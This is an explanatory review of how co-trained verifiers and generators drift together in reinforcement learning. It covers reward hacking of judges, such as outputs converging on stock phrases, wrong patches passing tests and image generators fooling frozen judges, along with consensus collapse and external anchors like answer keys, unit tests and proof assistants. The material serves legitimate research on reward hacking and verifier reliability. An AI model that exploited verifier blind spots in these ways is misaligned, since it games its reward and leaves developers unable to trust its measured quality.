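# Anchoring co-trained verifiers to external ground truth against joint drift

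## What a co-trained verifier is and what it means for it to drift

A co-trained verifier is a language model that judges another model's work while both are being trained. The other model, the generator, writes solutions to problems, such as a proof, a program or an answer to a chemistry question. The verifier reads each solution and returns a verdict, a score or a written criticism. That judgment serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and an algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Papers often call the generator the policy and the verifier a judge, a critic or a reward model.

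Developers give this role to a model because simple programs can check only some kinds of work. A script can compare a number with an answer key, and a test suite can run a piece of code, but neither can grade a proof in ordinary English. An answer key also covers only the last line of a solution. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model trained at the Chinese company DeepSeek to write and check such proofs, points out that a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. People could do the grading, but their time is expensive. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, describes dropping conventional reward models for hard-to-check tasks and training the generating network itself as the judge, with only a small set of human annotations. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also removes most of the outside opinion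 from training, which creates the risk of drift.

### One round of the loop

Details differ between systems, but a round of co-training usually has four steps.

1. The generator samples several solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. The verifier scores every solution. The verifier that Shao and colleagues built gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic holds but there are small errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.
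3. The training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring solutions become more likely.
4. The algorithm adjusts the verifier's weights too, using labels that mark the new solutions as correct or incorrect.

The next round then begins with both models slightly changed.

The verifier's labels can come from very different sources. *RL Tango* (2025) uses an answer key and rewards the verifier when its verdict agrees with the key. Shao and colleagues started with scores from mathematicians, but in their last two iterations they used an automated procedure instead, in which the model analyses each proof many times and then checks its own analyses. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside labels. Its model treats as true either the answer that most of its samples agree on or, where agreement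 is low, the answer it prefers when acting as verifier. These self-generated labels are called pseudo-labels.

Most of these systems update the generator with an algorithm named group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It takes a group of solutions to the same problem and compares each one's reward with the rest:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

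Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the generator writes eight solutions and the verifier accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Advantages depend only on differences within the group, so if the verifier accepts all eight or none, the generator learns nothing from that problem. The formula has no term for whether a solution is actually correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, observes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong solutions.

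### Why developers train the verifier as well

A frozen verifier falls behind as the generator improves, although training a good one once and freezing it would be simpler. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to problems with known answers. On mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker model's errors tended to be easy to spot, such as self-contradictions, while the stronger model tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so its wrong solutions read well.

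That experiment compared different generators, not one generator at different points in its training. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied a single image generator as it trained. The rank correlation between a frozen judge's scores and those of outside scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point.

Reinforcement learning also pushes the generator toward outputs that a fixed verifier wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which don't depend on what a solution looks like, from systematic errors, which depend on a feature such as its format or opening words. A generator can exploit systematic errors by learning to produce that feature. In one run they report, the judge tended to accept phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning, and 94% of the generator's outputs ended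 up as the words "Thought Process:".

Updating the verifier on fresh solutions can repair both faults. As the generator improves, it writes proofs whose flaws the verifier misses at first, and Shao and colleagues use those proofs as new training data. In *VeriFine* (2026), a system for reasoning about driving scenes, the correlation between the judge's scores and a teacher's rose from 0.55 to 0.85 as the developers refined the judge on cases it had got wrong.

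However, co-training changes the verifier's errors over time, which makes them harder for a developer to study than the fixed errors of a frozen verifier. How the verifier changes depends on its labels. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which an AI agent edits a program and its tests together. Scores on the agent's own tests can then rise while the program gets worse in real use.

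### Two models, or one model in two roles

Some developers keep the generator and the verifier as separate networks. *RL Tango* does this and alternates between them, training each for a number of steps. Others use a single network and switch its role with the prompt, which might be "solve this problem" in one call and "is this solution correct?" in the next. *DeepSeek-V4* and Li and colleagues use a single network, as does *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for tasks such as creative writing. A single network removes the need to run a second model to compute rewards, and it can apply what it learns about solving problems when it judges solutions. Shao and colleagues use a design between these two. They train the verifier first and then start the generator from a copy of it. In later rounds, the verifier starts from a version that can both solve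 problems and check solutions.

When the generator and verifier have separate weights, an update to the generator can raise its reward only by changing the solutions. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the two share weights, the same update can also raise the reward by making the model more lenient when it judges. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not favour better answers over more lenient judging, since both increase the reward. Blocking the direct path from the reward to the verifier's weights is not enough to prevent drift. When Chen and Pan did this, the verifier still shifted as a side effect of training the generator, because the two roles used the same weights.

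Dash and colleagues also worry that when a single network is both generator and verifier, the two roles share blind spots. The answers the model generates most easily may also be the ones it is most overconfident about when verifying. Two separate networks that started from the same original model would presumably have some of this problem too, although they no longer share weights.

### Ground truth and the verifier's errors

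A verifier is wrong when its judgment disagrees with ground truth, which here means whether a solution is actually correct, as determined by something outside the two models. Correctness depends on what the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi note that if the developer wants valid reasoning and not just a correct final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid argument is wrong, and a verifier that accepts it has made an error.

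A binary verifier can make two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. Many papers give the complements instead. For example, Zhou and colleagues report that detection of wrong solutions fell from 68% to 17%, which means the false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Both rates depend on the set of solutions as well as on the verifier. In that comparison, the verifier had the same weights throughout and only the solutions differed.

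When the verifier gives a score between 0 and 1, the matching idea is calibration. A verifier is calibrated if its scores agree with how often solutions are correct, so that about 80% of the solutions it scores at 0.8 are right. Calibration has to hold on the solutions the generator is producing now, since those earn the rewards. Dash and colleagues stress that calibration on a stored test set is not sufficient.

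### A worked example

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 solutions, of which 400 are correct. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 480 solutions, 360 correct and 120 wrong, so 75% of the accepted solutions are correct. If each acceptance earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.48.

Some rounds later, the generator still produces 400 correct solutions in 1,000, but the verifier's false-positive rate has risen to 50%. The verifier still accepts 360 correct solutions, but it now accepts 300 wrong ones. The average reward has risen by more than a third, to 0.66, and only about 55% of accepted solutions are correct.

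A developer who sees only the reward curve cannot tell this from success. If the verifier had not changed, an average reward of 0.66 would have meant the generator had improved to about 657 correct solutions.

| | Correct solutions | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Average reward | Share of accepted that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 360 | 120 | 0.48 | 75% |
| Verifier more lenient, generator no better | 400 | 360 | 300 | 0.66 | 55% |
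| Generator better, verifier unchanged | about 657 | about 591 | about 69 | 0.66 | about 90% |

The lenient case is likely to get worse in later rounds. Gupta and Joshi show that, when errors depend only on whether a solution is correct, the useful part of the training signal is proportional to 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor.) In the example, that difference drops from 0.7 to 0.4, so the generator has less to learn from. If the errors are systematic, the generator also learns to produce whatever feature gets bad solutions accepted. And if the verifier is next trained on its own verdicts, 300 wrong solutions enter its training data marked as correct.

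In joint drift, the generator and the verifier move away from the truth together, so the reward inside the loop rises while real quality stalls or falls. Chen and Pan use a related term, "self-verifier capture", for a rise in the model's score of its own images alongside a fall in the scores from outside judges. Their definition excludes cases where quality only stalls, but it includes a generator that exploits a judge whose weights never change. The effect can be large in language models. When Dash and colleagues let a single model grade itself with no safeguards, its accuracy on a test of instruction-following fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

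### Anchors

An anchor is an item or check whose label comes from outside the training loop. Developers use anchors to keep the verifier accurate. There are four main kinds.

- **Known answers.** The developer picks problems with a trusted answer key and compares the verifier's verdicts with it. *Kimi K2* keeps updating its critic on problems of this sort, in the hope that the discipline carries over to tasks that have no key.
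- **Mechanical checkers.** A program settles whether the solution works. Unit tests do this for code, and a proof assistant such as Lean does it for mathematics, provided that someone has written the proof in its formal language.
- **Checks on criticisms.** A verifier can give a flawed proof the right low score and cite errors that are not there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's written criticisms, asking whether the errors exist and justify the score, and trained a second model on those ratings to do the same. They call this meta-verification. When a model does the checking, it is an anchor only to the extent that the experts' ratings still constrain it.
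- **Human checks.** A qualified person reads the solution and marks it. This works for almost any task, but it is slow, and it becomes slower as the errors become subtler.

Any of these can be used to train the verifier or to measure it, but the two uses need separate items. In training, the developer uses the label in the update to push the verifier towards the right verdict. In measurement, the developer compares verdicts with labels to estimate the two error rates. The items reserved for measurement are called a gold set, and the developer keeps them out of training because a verifier may do well on items it has fitted without doing well on others. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* tests an arrangement that uses outside checks only for measurement. It uses a small set of checks, hidden from the agent, to decide whether to accept each change the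 agent makes, and it blocked the most damaging changes.

Even a small measurement of this kind can be useful. In the example above, a developer with outside labels for 100 randomly chosen accepted solutions would expect about 55 to be correct if the verifier had become lenient, and about 90 if the generator had really improved.

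## How a generator and its verifier go wrong together, and whether outside labels are needed

A verifier's scores can stop tracking the truth through three mechanisms, which call for different repairs.

In exploitation, the generator learns to produce wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. In rewriting, an update meant to change the generator's solutions also changes the verifier, because the two share weights. In staleness, a frozen verifier becomes less reliable as the generator's outputs change. This can happen without exploitation if the generator stops making the errors that the verifier was good at catching.

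### Separating the mechanisms in an image generator

Chen and Pan designed an experiment to distinguish exploitation from rewriting. Their main test model, Scale-RAE, draws an image from a text prompt and can also answer questions about images, so it serves as its own verifier. The reward for an image is how strongly the model favours the answer "yes" when asked whether the image matches the prompt.

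The researchers trained four versions of the model, varying what the verifier scored and which weights computed the score. The verifier scored either how well the image matched the prompt or, as a control, how well the model could restore the image after the researchers added noise to it. A shared verifier used the current weights, which change with every update to the generator, and a frozen verifier used the starting weights throughout. They trained the same parts of the generator in all four versions for 2,000 steps, with five random seeds each. They then measured quality with GenEval, an automated test of whether images contain what the prompt describes.

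| What the verifier scored | Verifier's weights | Change in GenEval (points) | Variety of images (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Match to the prompt | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Restoring a noisy image | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Restoring a noisy image | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

The verifier was frozen, so the 7.6-point loss is evidence that the generator exploited it. The images still looked normal and varied, but some details did not match the prompt. A white truck became a van, and a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer. In the control versions, the images became much less varied but GenEval scores hardly changed, so the loss was not a general effect of a model rewarding itself.

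Sharing weights led to a further loss of 1.8 points, but that alone is not enough to show rewriting, because shared weights also allow exploitation. Chen and Pan therefore tested the verifier directly. Before training, they assembled 300 prompts, each with one good and one bad image, and never used these images for rewards. At the start, the verifier had a 0.812 probability of scoring a good image above a bad one, where 0.5 is chance. With shared weights, this probability fell in all five runs, to a median of 0.630. The drop was largest for bad images that nearly matched the prompt. With frozen weights, it stayed at 0.812 because the verifier could not change. The gap between the rise in self-reward and the change in outside scores was also larger in every shared run than in any of the five frozen runs, which would happen by chance 1 in 252 times.

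So freezing the verifier prevents rewriting, but in this experiment it would have avoided less than a fifth of the GenEval loss.

The outside scores came from three models that other researchers had trained to predict human preferences. These models also make errors, so their scores are not ground truth. Chen and Pan checked the result with a small blind study in which three people compared images for 100 prompts. Excluding ties, the raters judged the untrained model's image more faithful to the prompt in 68% of comparisons with the frozen-verifier version and 74% with the shared one. The outside models agreed with the raters' majority choice on 76% of the pairs that had one. People could therefore see the decline in quality, but its exact size is uncertain because the measures are imperfect. The four-way comparison also covers only one image generator. A second one, Show-o2, lost 3.6 GenEval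 points in a simpler test with a verifier that the researchers locked early in training.

### Refreshing the verifier on its own labels

Staleness was severe in the same study. An obvious remedy is to update the verifier on recent outputs from time to time, which requires deciding who labels them.

Chen and Pan tried updating the verifier with its own labels. They trained the generator for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they had the verifier label the generator's newest images, trained it on those labels, and froze it again. After each refresh, correlation with the outside models recovered briefly and then declined. Its peak fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth (medians over three seeds), probably because the labels on the new images only repeated the verifier's existing judgments, including its mistakes. Chen and Pan eventually propose adding outside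 scores for a small share of the images.

### The consensus trap

Language models can also label their own training data by majority vote. The most common final answer to each problem becomes the pseudo-label, and solutions that reach it earn the reward. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026; a separate group from Chen and Pan) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through this training on the MATH dataset of mathematics problems. Label accuracy, the share of problems on which the majority answer is right, stayed at around 70%. Reward accuracy, the share of individual rewards that match what an answer key would have given, fell from about 95% to about 80%.

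Reward accuracy can start out higher than label accuracy because many solutions still get the correct reward when the majority vote picks a wrong answer. Suppose the model samples 64 solutions to a problem. Ten reach the same wrong answer, six reach the right one, and 48 are scattered over other wrong answers. The vote picks the answer shared by the ten, so those ten are wrongly rewarded and the six correct solutions get nothing. The other 48 correctly get nothing, so 75% of the rewards are right.

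Training makes the popular answer more common. Later, perhaps 60 of the 64 samples give it, one gives the right answer and three give something else. Only the rewards for those last three are then correct, which is less than 5%. The label was wrong from the beginning, but it makes far more of the rewards wrong once the samples agree. If every sample on every problem agreed, reward accuracy would equal label accuracy, so reward accuracy could still have fallen further in the run that Pan and colleagues report.

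In what has been called the consensus trap, a model's samples come to agree broadly on wrong answers as training continues. Discarding problems on which the samples disagree therefore helps only at first. Agreement rises throughout training, so a developer who treats it as a sign of quality will miss the problem.

### Why collapse spreads from one problem to the next

The consensus trap can operate on a single problem, and with longer training the damage can spread until the model gives the same answer to every problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that small training sets prevent collapse in label-free training. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites their finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or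 more, and proposes an explanation.

Ding's explanation is that problems share parameters. A shared parameter might make the model favour short answers, a certain format or a particular number, whatever the question. In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the developer takes three samples per problem. If the model answers + with probability p, majority-vote training pulls it towards + with an average strength of

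p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

and a negative value means a pull towards −. Suppose that p is 0.6 on half the problems and 0.4 on the rest. The pulls are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel and the shared parameter stays where it is. Now suppose that a chance shift in the shared parameter raises the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.45. The pulls become +0.068 and −0.025, and the shared parameter moves further towards +.

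In this model, a shared shift grows while p is between about 0.21 and 0.79 and shrinks outside that range, where predictions are more confident. For example, if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a similar shift takes them to about 0.92 and 0.12. The pulls are then +0.062 and −0.080, which together push the shared parameter back.

The number of problems matters because it sets how long they stay undecided. With N problems, each problem's own parameters receive 1/N of the training signal, whereas the shared parameter collects the signal from all of them. A larger training set therefore gives a shared shift more time to grow before the individual problems settle. Ding derives an approximate critical number of problems:

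N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, δ is the size of the initial random shift, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. Above N_c, every problem ends up with the same answer. In simulations with λ between 0.035 and 0.28, N_c ranged from 5,750 down to 60. In the runs that collapsed, the model's own estimate of its reward reached 0.999 while its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

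Ding also trained a small transformer, without labels, to judge which of two groups of digits has the larger sum. A version built without a shared direction never collapsed, but it did collapse when Ding added one back. In another test, Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on a balanced rule unrelated to the task. A developer who monitored only the balance of answers would have missed the drop in accuracy.

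The theory is less successful at forecasting. Predictions from the network's initial state matched the outcome in 71% of cases, which is no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the explanation is still a hypothesis for such models.

### The case for doing without outside labels

CoVerRL, which Pan and colleagues developed to escape the consensus trap, is the best evidence that a model can improve as both generator and verifier without outside labels. It uses one model in both roles, and uses the generator's votes and the verifier's verdicts to correct each other.

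1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model, now prompted as a verifier, checks up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer, going through them step by step. If it accepts half of them or fewer, the algorithm drops the problem for that round.
3. For the problems that remain, the algorithm builds training data for the verifier. It rewards verdicts of "correct" on solutions with the majority answer. It then takes a solution with the least common answer, collects the same number of verdicts on it and rewards those that reject it.
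4. Wherever the verifier has rejected a solution, the model writes six revisions and earns a reward for each that reaches the majority answer.
5. A variant of GRPO updates the model on the solutions, verdicts and revisions together.

The votes give the verifier noisy but useful labels, as long as common answers are right more often than rare ones. Unlike voting, the verifier reads the reasoning, so it can reject a popular answer that rests on a bad step. Removing such answers gives both roles cleaner labels in the next round. Reading the reasoning seems to matter, because when Pan and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning, its verdicts shrank to a single sentence within 100 steps and were less accurate.

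In Qwen3-1.7B, reward accuracy stayed above 90% and label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. Across three models, average accuracy on four tests was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with majority voting alone, counting answers that the model corrected after checking them. On the MATH500 test, self-verification accuracy (the share of its own solutions that a model judges correctly) rose from 55.8% to 81.2% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 54.0% to 86.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.0% to 77.2% for Llama-3.2-3B. The improvement over voting depended on training the verifier. When the researchers froze it, Qwen3-1.7B solved 64.6% of MATH500 problems at the first attempt, about the same as with voting alone (65.1%) and below the full method (69.0%).

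However, part of the rise in self-verification accuracy comes from better solutions, not better judging. A verifier that accepted every solution would have scored 53.5% on Qwen3-1.7B before training and 69.0% after, because those are the shares of its solutions that were correct. The actual verifier's lead over this baseline grew from about 2 points to about 12, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the 25-point gain in self-verification accuracy. Its false-positive rate fell from about 78% to about 50% during training, so it still accepted about half of the wrong solutions, while its false-negative rate stayed near 5%. The skill also did not always transfer. Llama's self-verification accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 56.9% to 55.2%.

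The tests also do not cover some important cases. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and training lasted two passes through the MATH problems, so drift that takes longer to build up would not have appeared. More importantly, the majority was usually right from the start. On a task where it is usually wrong, most of the solutions that CoVerRL labels correct would be wrong, and the verifier would learn to accept popular mistakes. Votes and verdicts could then agree more often while both became less accurate. The method also needs short final answers that a program can count, which proofs and essays do not have.

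Its stability also depends on design choices. Pan and colleagues combined majority votes with an existing method for training a model to check and revise its work. That method used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and did not balance the verifier's data. The verifier learned to reject almost everything, and the accuracy of the model's final answers fell from about 45% to nearly zero.

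Pan and colleagues needed MATH's answer key to tell that reward accuracy stayed above 90%. A developer who used CoVerRL on problems without an answer key could not track reward accuracy this way.

### Two worlds that look the same from inside

A better way of combining votes and verdicts might close some of these gaps, but there is a limit to what any such method can guarantee. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) proves a proposition titled "No anchor without verification", where "verification" means paying to learn the true outcome rather than consulting a model.

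To see the idea behind the proof, imagine 1,000 yes-or-no questions about chemistry and two possible worlds, A and B. The true answer to each question in world B is the opposite of its true answer in world A. Without an outside check, all the information available to the training run is the same in both worlds, including the questions, the generator's samples, the votes and the verifier's criticisms.

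Because training receives the same information in both worlds, it produces the same generator. If that generator gets 80% of the questions right in world A, it gets 20% right in world B. More generally, a score of s in one world means a score of 1 − s in the other, so no training procedure that relies on internal evidence alone can guarantee better than chance (50%) in both, even though a perfect score is possible in each.

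Training involves chance, so a run can produce many different generators, each with the same probability in world A as in world B. Every one of them scores 50% or less in at least one of the worlds. The probability of such a score in A plus the probability in B is therefore at least 1, so in one of the worlds it is at least one half. In Wang's version, the best achievable score, V*, can be below 100%, and in one of the two worlds the learner falls short of V* by at least V* − ½ with a probability of at least one half.

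Wang's learner can also buy "audits", which reveal hidden facts about a task but not whether the outcome was good. The proposition still holds if the audits look the same in both worlds. In Wang's experiments, a learner with audits but no verified outcomes did no better than chance on any of seven tasks. This suggests that more detailed evidence about a solution does not help a co-trained verifier unless something links that evidence to correctness.

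The same reasoning applies when only part of a dataset could be reversed. Suppose the internal evidence settles 90% of the questions correctly but fits two opposite sets of answers to the other 10%, perhaps because the model's training text repeats a mistake. In one of the two worlds, the generator again has a probability of at least one half of scoring 50% or less on that tenth, which lowers its overall accuracy by at least 5 percentage points.

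### When internal evidence is enough

As an exception to the proposition, Wang notes that verification is unnecessary if the evidence already identifies the outcome, because then no reversed world fits what the learner sees. For example, if the task is to factor a number, multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right.

CoVerRL's success is compatible with the proposition because the method assumes that common answers are usually right, which rules out the reversed world. The assumption held on MATH, but Pan and colleagues know this from the answer key and could not have learned it from the votes alone.

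In mathematics there are never two such worlds, because the statement of a problem fixes its answer. A perfect reasoner would therefore need no labels for mathematics, and Wang's proposition does not cover a verifier that fails to work out what a problem implies. The case for outside labels in mathematics rests more on experiments, such as the finding that CoVerRL's verifier still accepted about half of the wrong solutions. The proposition applies more directly to tasks that depend on facts about the world, such as whether a chemical reaction works or whether a patch will satisfy its users.

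The proposition also does not imply that a developer needs many labels. One trusted answer is enough to tell world A from world B, since they disagree on every question. Real uncertainty is rarely so simple, because a model can be right about one kind of problem and wrong about another. Even so, checking 5% of the responses was enough in one of Wang's own experiments.

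## Choosing a source of ground truth and measuring its own errors

Every source of outside labels makes some mistakes, and a verifier trained on those labels will learn the mistakes. For example, if an answer checker rejects correct answers written in words, the verifier will probably learn to reject them too. Sources differ in what their labels certify, how much they cost, which tasks they cover and which way they tend to err.

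| Source | What a pass certifies | Main cost | Tasks it reaches | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer matches the key | Writing the key | Questions with one short answer | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Reference solution | A judge finds that the solution agrees with a worked one | Expert writing, plus a judge for each comparison | Proofs and derivations | Depends on the judge; model judges mostly accept too much |
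| Unit tests | The program behaves as expected on the tested inputs | Writing good tests | Code | Accepts programs that fail on untested inputs |
| Proof assistant | The proof establishes the formal statement | Translating problem and proof into a formal language | Mathematics and precisely specified software | Either way, if the formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Real-world outcome | The predicted event happened | Waiting, and often an experiment | Forecasts, experiments, products in use | Either way, through luck |
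| Expert label | A qualified person judged the solution correct | Up to days of work per item | Almost anything | Either way |

### Answer keys and the programs that apply them

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a solution, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, after confirming that these closely matched human verdicts. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, a false-negative rate of 14%. On a set of general science questions, one checker accepted just 47% of correct answers. The checkers also missed more correct answers when the generator was stronger.

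Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a larger figure in *TinyV*, where 38.5% of the 226,000 responses that one checker rejected were correct. Their abstract describes this as a share of all responses, but it is a share of rejections. They sampled about a million responses, so if most of the others were correct and accepted, the false-negative rate would be nearer 10%. The most common causes of these wrongful rejections were natural language in the answer or the key, formatting, and differences in notation.

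Many of these errors depend on how a developer configures the checker. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Four checker set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the set-ups were configurations of the same library, and they disagreed on half of the cases. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. These percentages describe constructed rewrites, so they don't predict how often a checker will fail on a real generator's answers.

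Xin also changed correct answers into wrong ones. One checker tolerated a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more. A developer can run both tests without human labels, because the way each variant is made determines the right verdict.

### When the key is wrong

Even answer keys written by leading experts can contain errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. One of them took about a day to solve, even for a physicist who had co-written the paper it builds on. The researchers at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with the model, whose final score was 49 out of 50. Two other questions left a convention unspecified, so the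 researchers had to accept more than one answer.

The researchers found these errors because the model disagreed with the key. If a model and a key share a mistake, no disagreement prompts anyone to recheck the key. A team that corrects keys only after disagreements will therefore fix the errors that lower the generator's score and leave those that raise it.

Wrong answer keys matter more as the generator improves. Suppose 20 keys in 1,000 are wrong and a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key. If the generator solves half of the problems, the checker rejects 510 answers, of which 10 are correct. If it solves 98%, the checker rejects about 40 answers, and about half of those are correct. A verifier trained on these rejections would get almost as many correct answers labeled as errors as real errors.

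### Reference solutions and expert labels

A reference solution is useful for proofs because it contains the reasoning as well as the result, but someone still has to judge whether a solution that differs from it is equally good. Language models that do this usually err more by accepting wrong solutions than by rejecting correct ones, the reverse of rule-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on the MATH-500 test, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions. In another study, a reward model accepted only 2% of the corrupted solutions but rejected 39% of the correct ones.

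Training a judge to be more accurate does not necessarily make it a better source of rewards. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and the generator trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests. They then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers, which raised the share of correct answers it recognised when rechecking from 49% to 62%. But the generator learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge and averaged 55.6% at best.

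Expert labels contain mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of human judgments on individual steps in math solutions.

### Tests, formal proofs and outcomes

Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because they cover only some inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), in which an automated attacker looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. In the same study, 61.9% of the tests written by language models had the opposite fault and rejected the reference patch.

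Adding more tests helps, but the new tests need checking too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a model on short Python tasks with about three tests each, then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed a larger set of about 105 tests per task. Only about half had real bugs.

Proof assistants offer the strongest guarantee, but only for the formal statement. Lean does not check whether this statement expresses the intended problem, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. Their automated checks of five collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, of which they confirmed 398 mechanically. Some statements were trivially true, so proving them showed nothing, and others were false because the translator had left out a condition. A team therefore needs someone to compare the formal statements with the original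 problems before using Lean's verdicts as labels.

Real-world outcomes can serve as ground truth for tasks that have no answer key, test or formal statement. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, argue that a generator can learn to fool any fixed judge but can only predict real events. To address the usual objection that outcomes are too rare and slow to reward every solution, they propose training a second model to predict outcomes, using its predictions as immediate rewards, and correcting it as outcomes arrive. They tested this only on programs, where the outcome is the result of running the code and arrives within moments. Slower outcomes would leave the second model uncorrected for longer. Luck can also make an outcome misleading, as when a sound medical decision turns out badly.

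### Why random errors mostly slow learning

The rate at which a source errs matters less than whether the generator can learn to cause the errors. Consider first a verifier whose errors depend only on whether a solution is correct. On average, a correct solution earns 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR, where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. The difference between them is

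J = 1 − FPR − FNR

which statisticians call Youden's index. This is the factor mentioned earlier that scales the training signal, and the first worked example shows why. At its start, 400 of the 1,000 solutions are correct, J is 0.7 and the average reward is 0.48. Correct solutions earn 0.9 on average, which is 0.42 above that, and wrong ones earn 0.2, which is 0.28 below it. A perfect verifier would give an average reward of 0.4, with correct solutions 0.6 above it and wrong ones 0.4 below. Both gaps have shrunk to exactly 0.7 of their size.

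GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of correct solutions then exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. In the example, this is 1.40, compared with 2.04 for a perfect verifier. In their model of training, the share of wrong solutions, p, changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

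If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and a lower J mainly slows this down. If J is zero, the model learns nothing on average, and if J is negative, wrong solutions come to dominate. Rad and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python.

Random errors are relatively harmless because they give the generator nothing to exploit. Every wrong solution has the same 20% chance of acceptance, so the generator can raise its average reward only by being correct. Random errors can still reduce final accuracy when training time is limited. Gupta and Joshi report that in the Python experiments, the score at J = 0.3 was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. In another study they cite, training of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards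 flipped, even though J was still 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee that training will succeed.

### Errors the generator can learn to trigger

The calculation changes if the verifier's mistakes depend on some feature of the solution. Suppose that 120 of the 600 wrong solutions contain a certain phrase, and the verifier accepts all of these and rejects the other 480. The false-positive rate is still 20% and J is still 0.7. But the wrong solutions with the phrase now earn 0.52 more than the average reward, while correct solutions earn only 0.42 more, so training favours the phrase more strongly than correctness. J does not reflect this because it describes only the average over all wrong solutions, which is still 0.28 below the mean.

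As the phrase spreads, the false-positive rate rises. If the verifier accepts everything that contains the phrase and the generator always includes it, every solution gets the same reward and learning stops. This can happen even if J was 0.7 when measured at the start.

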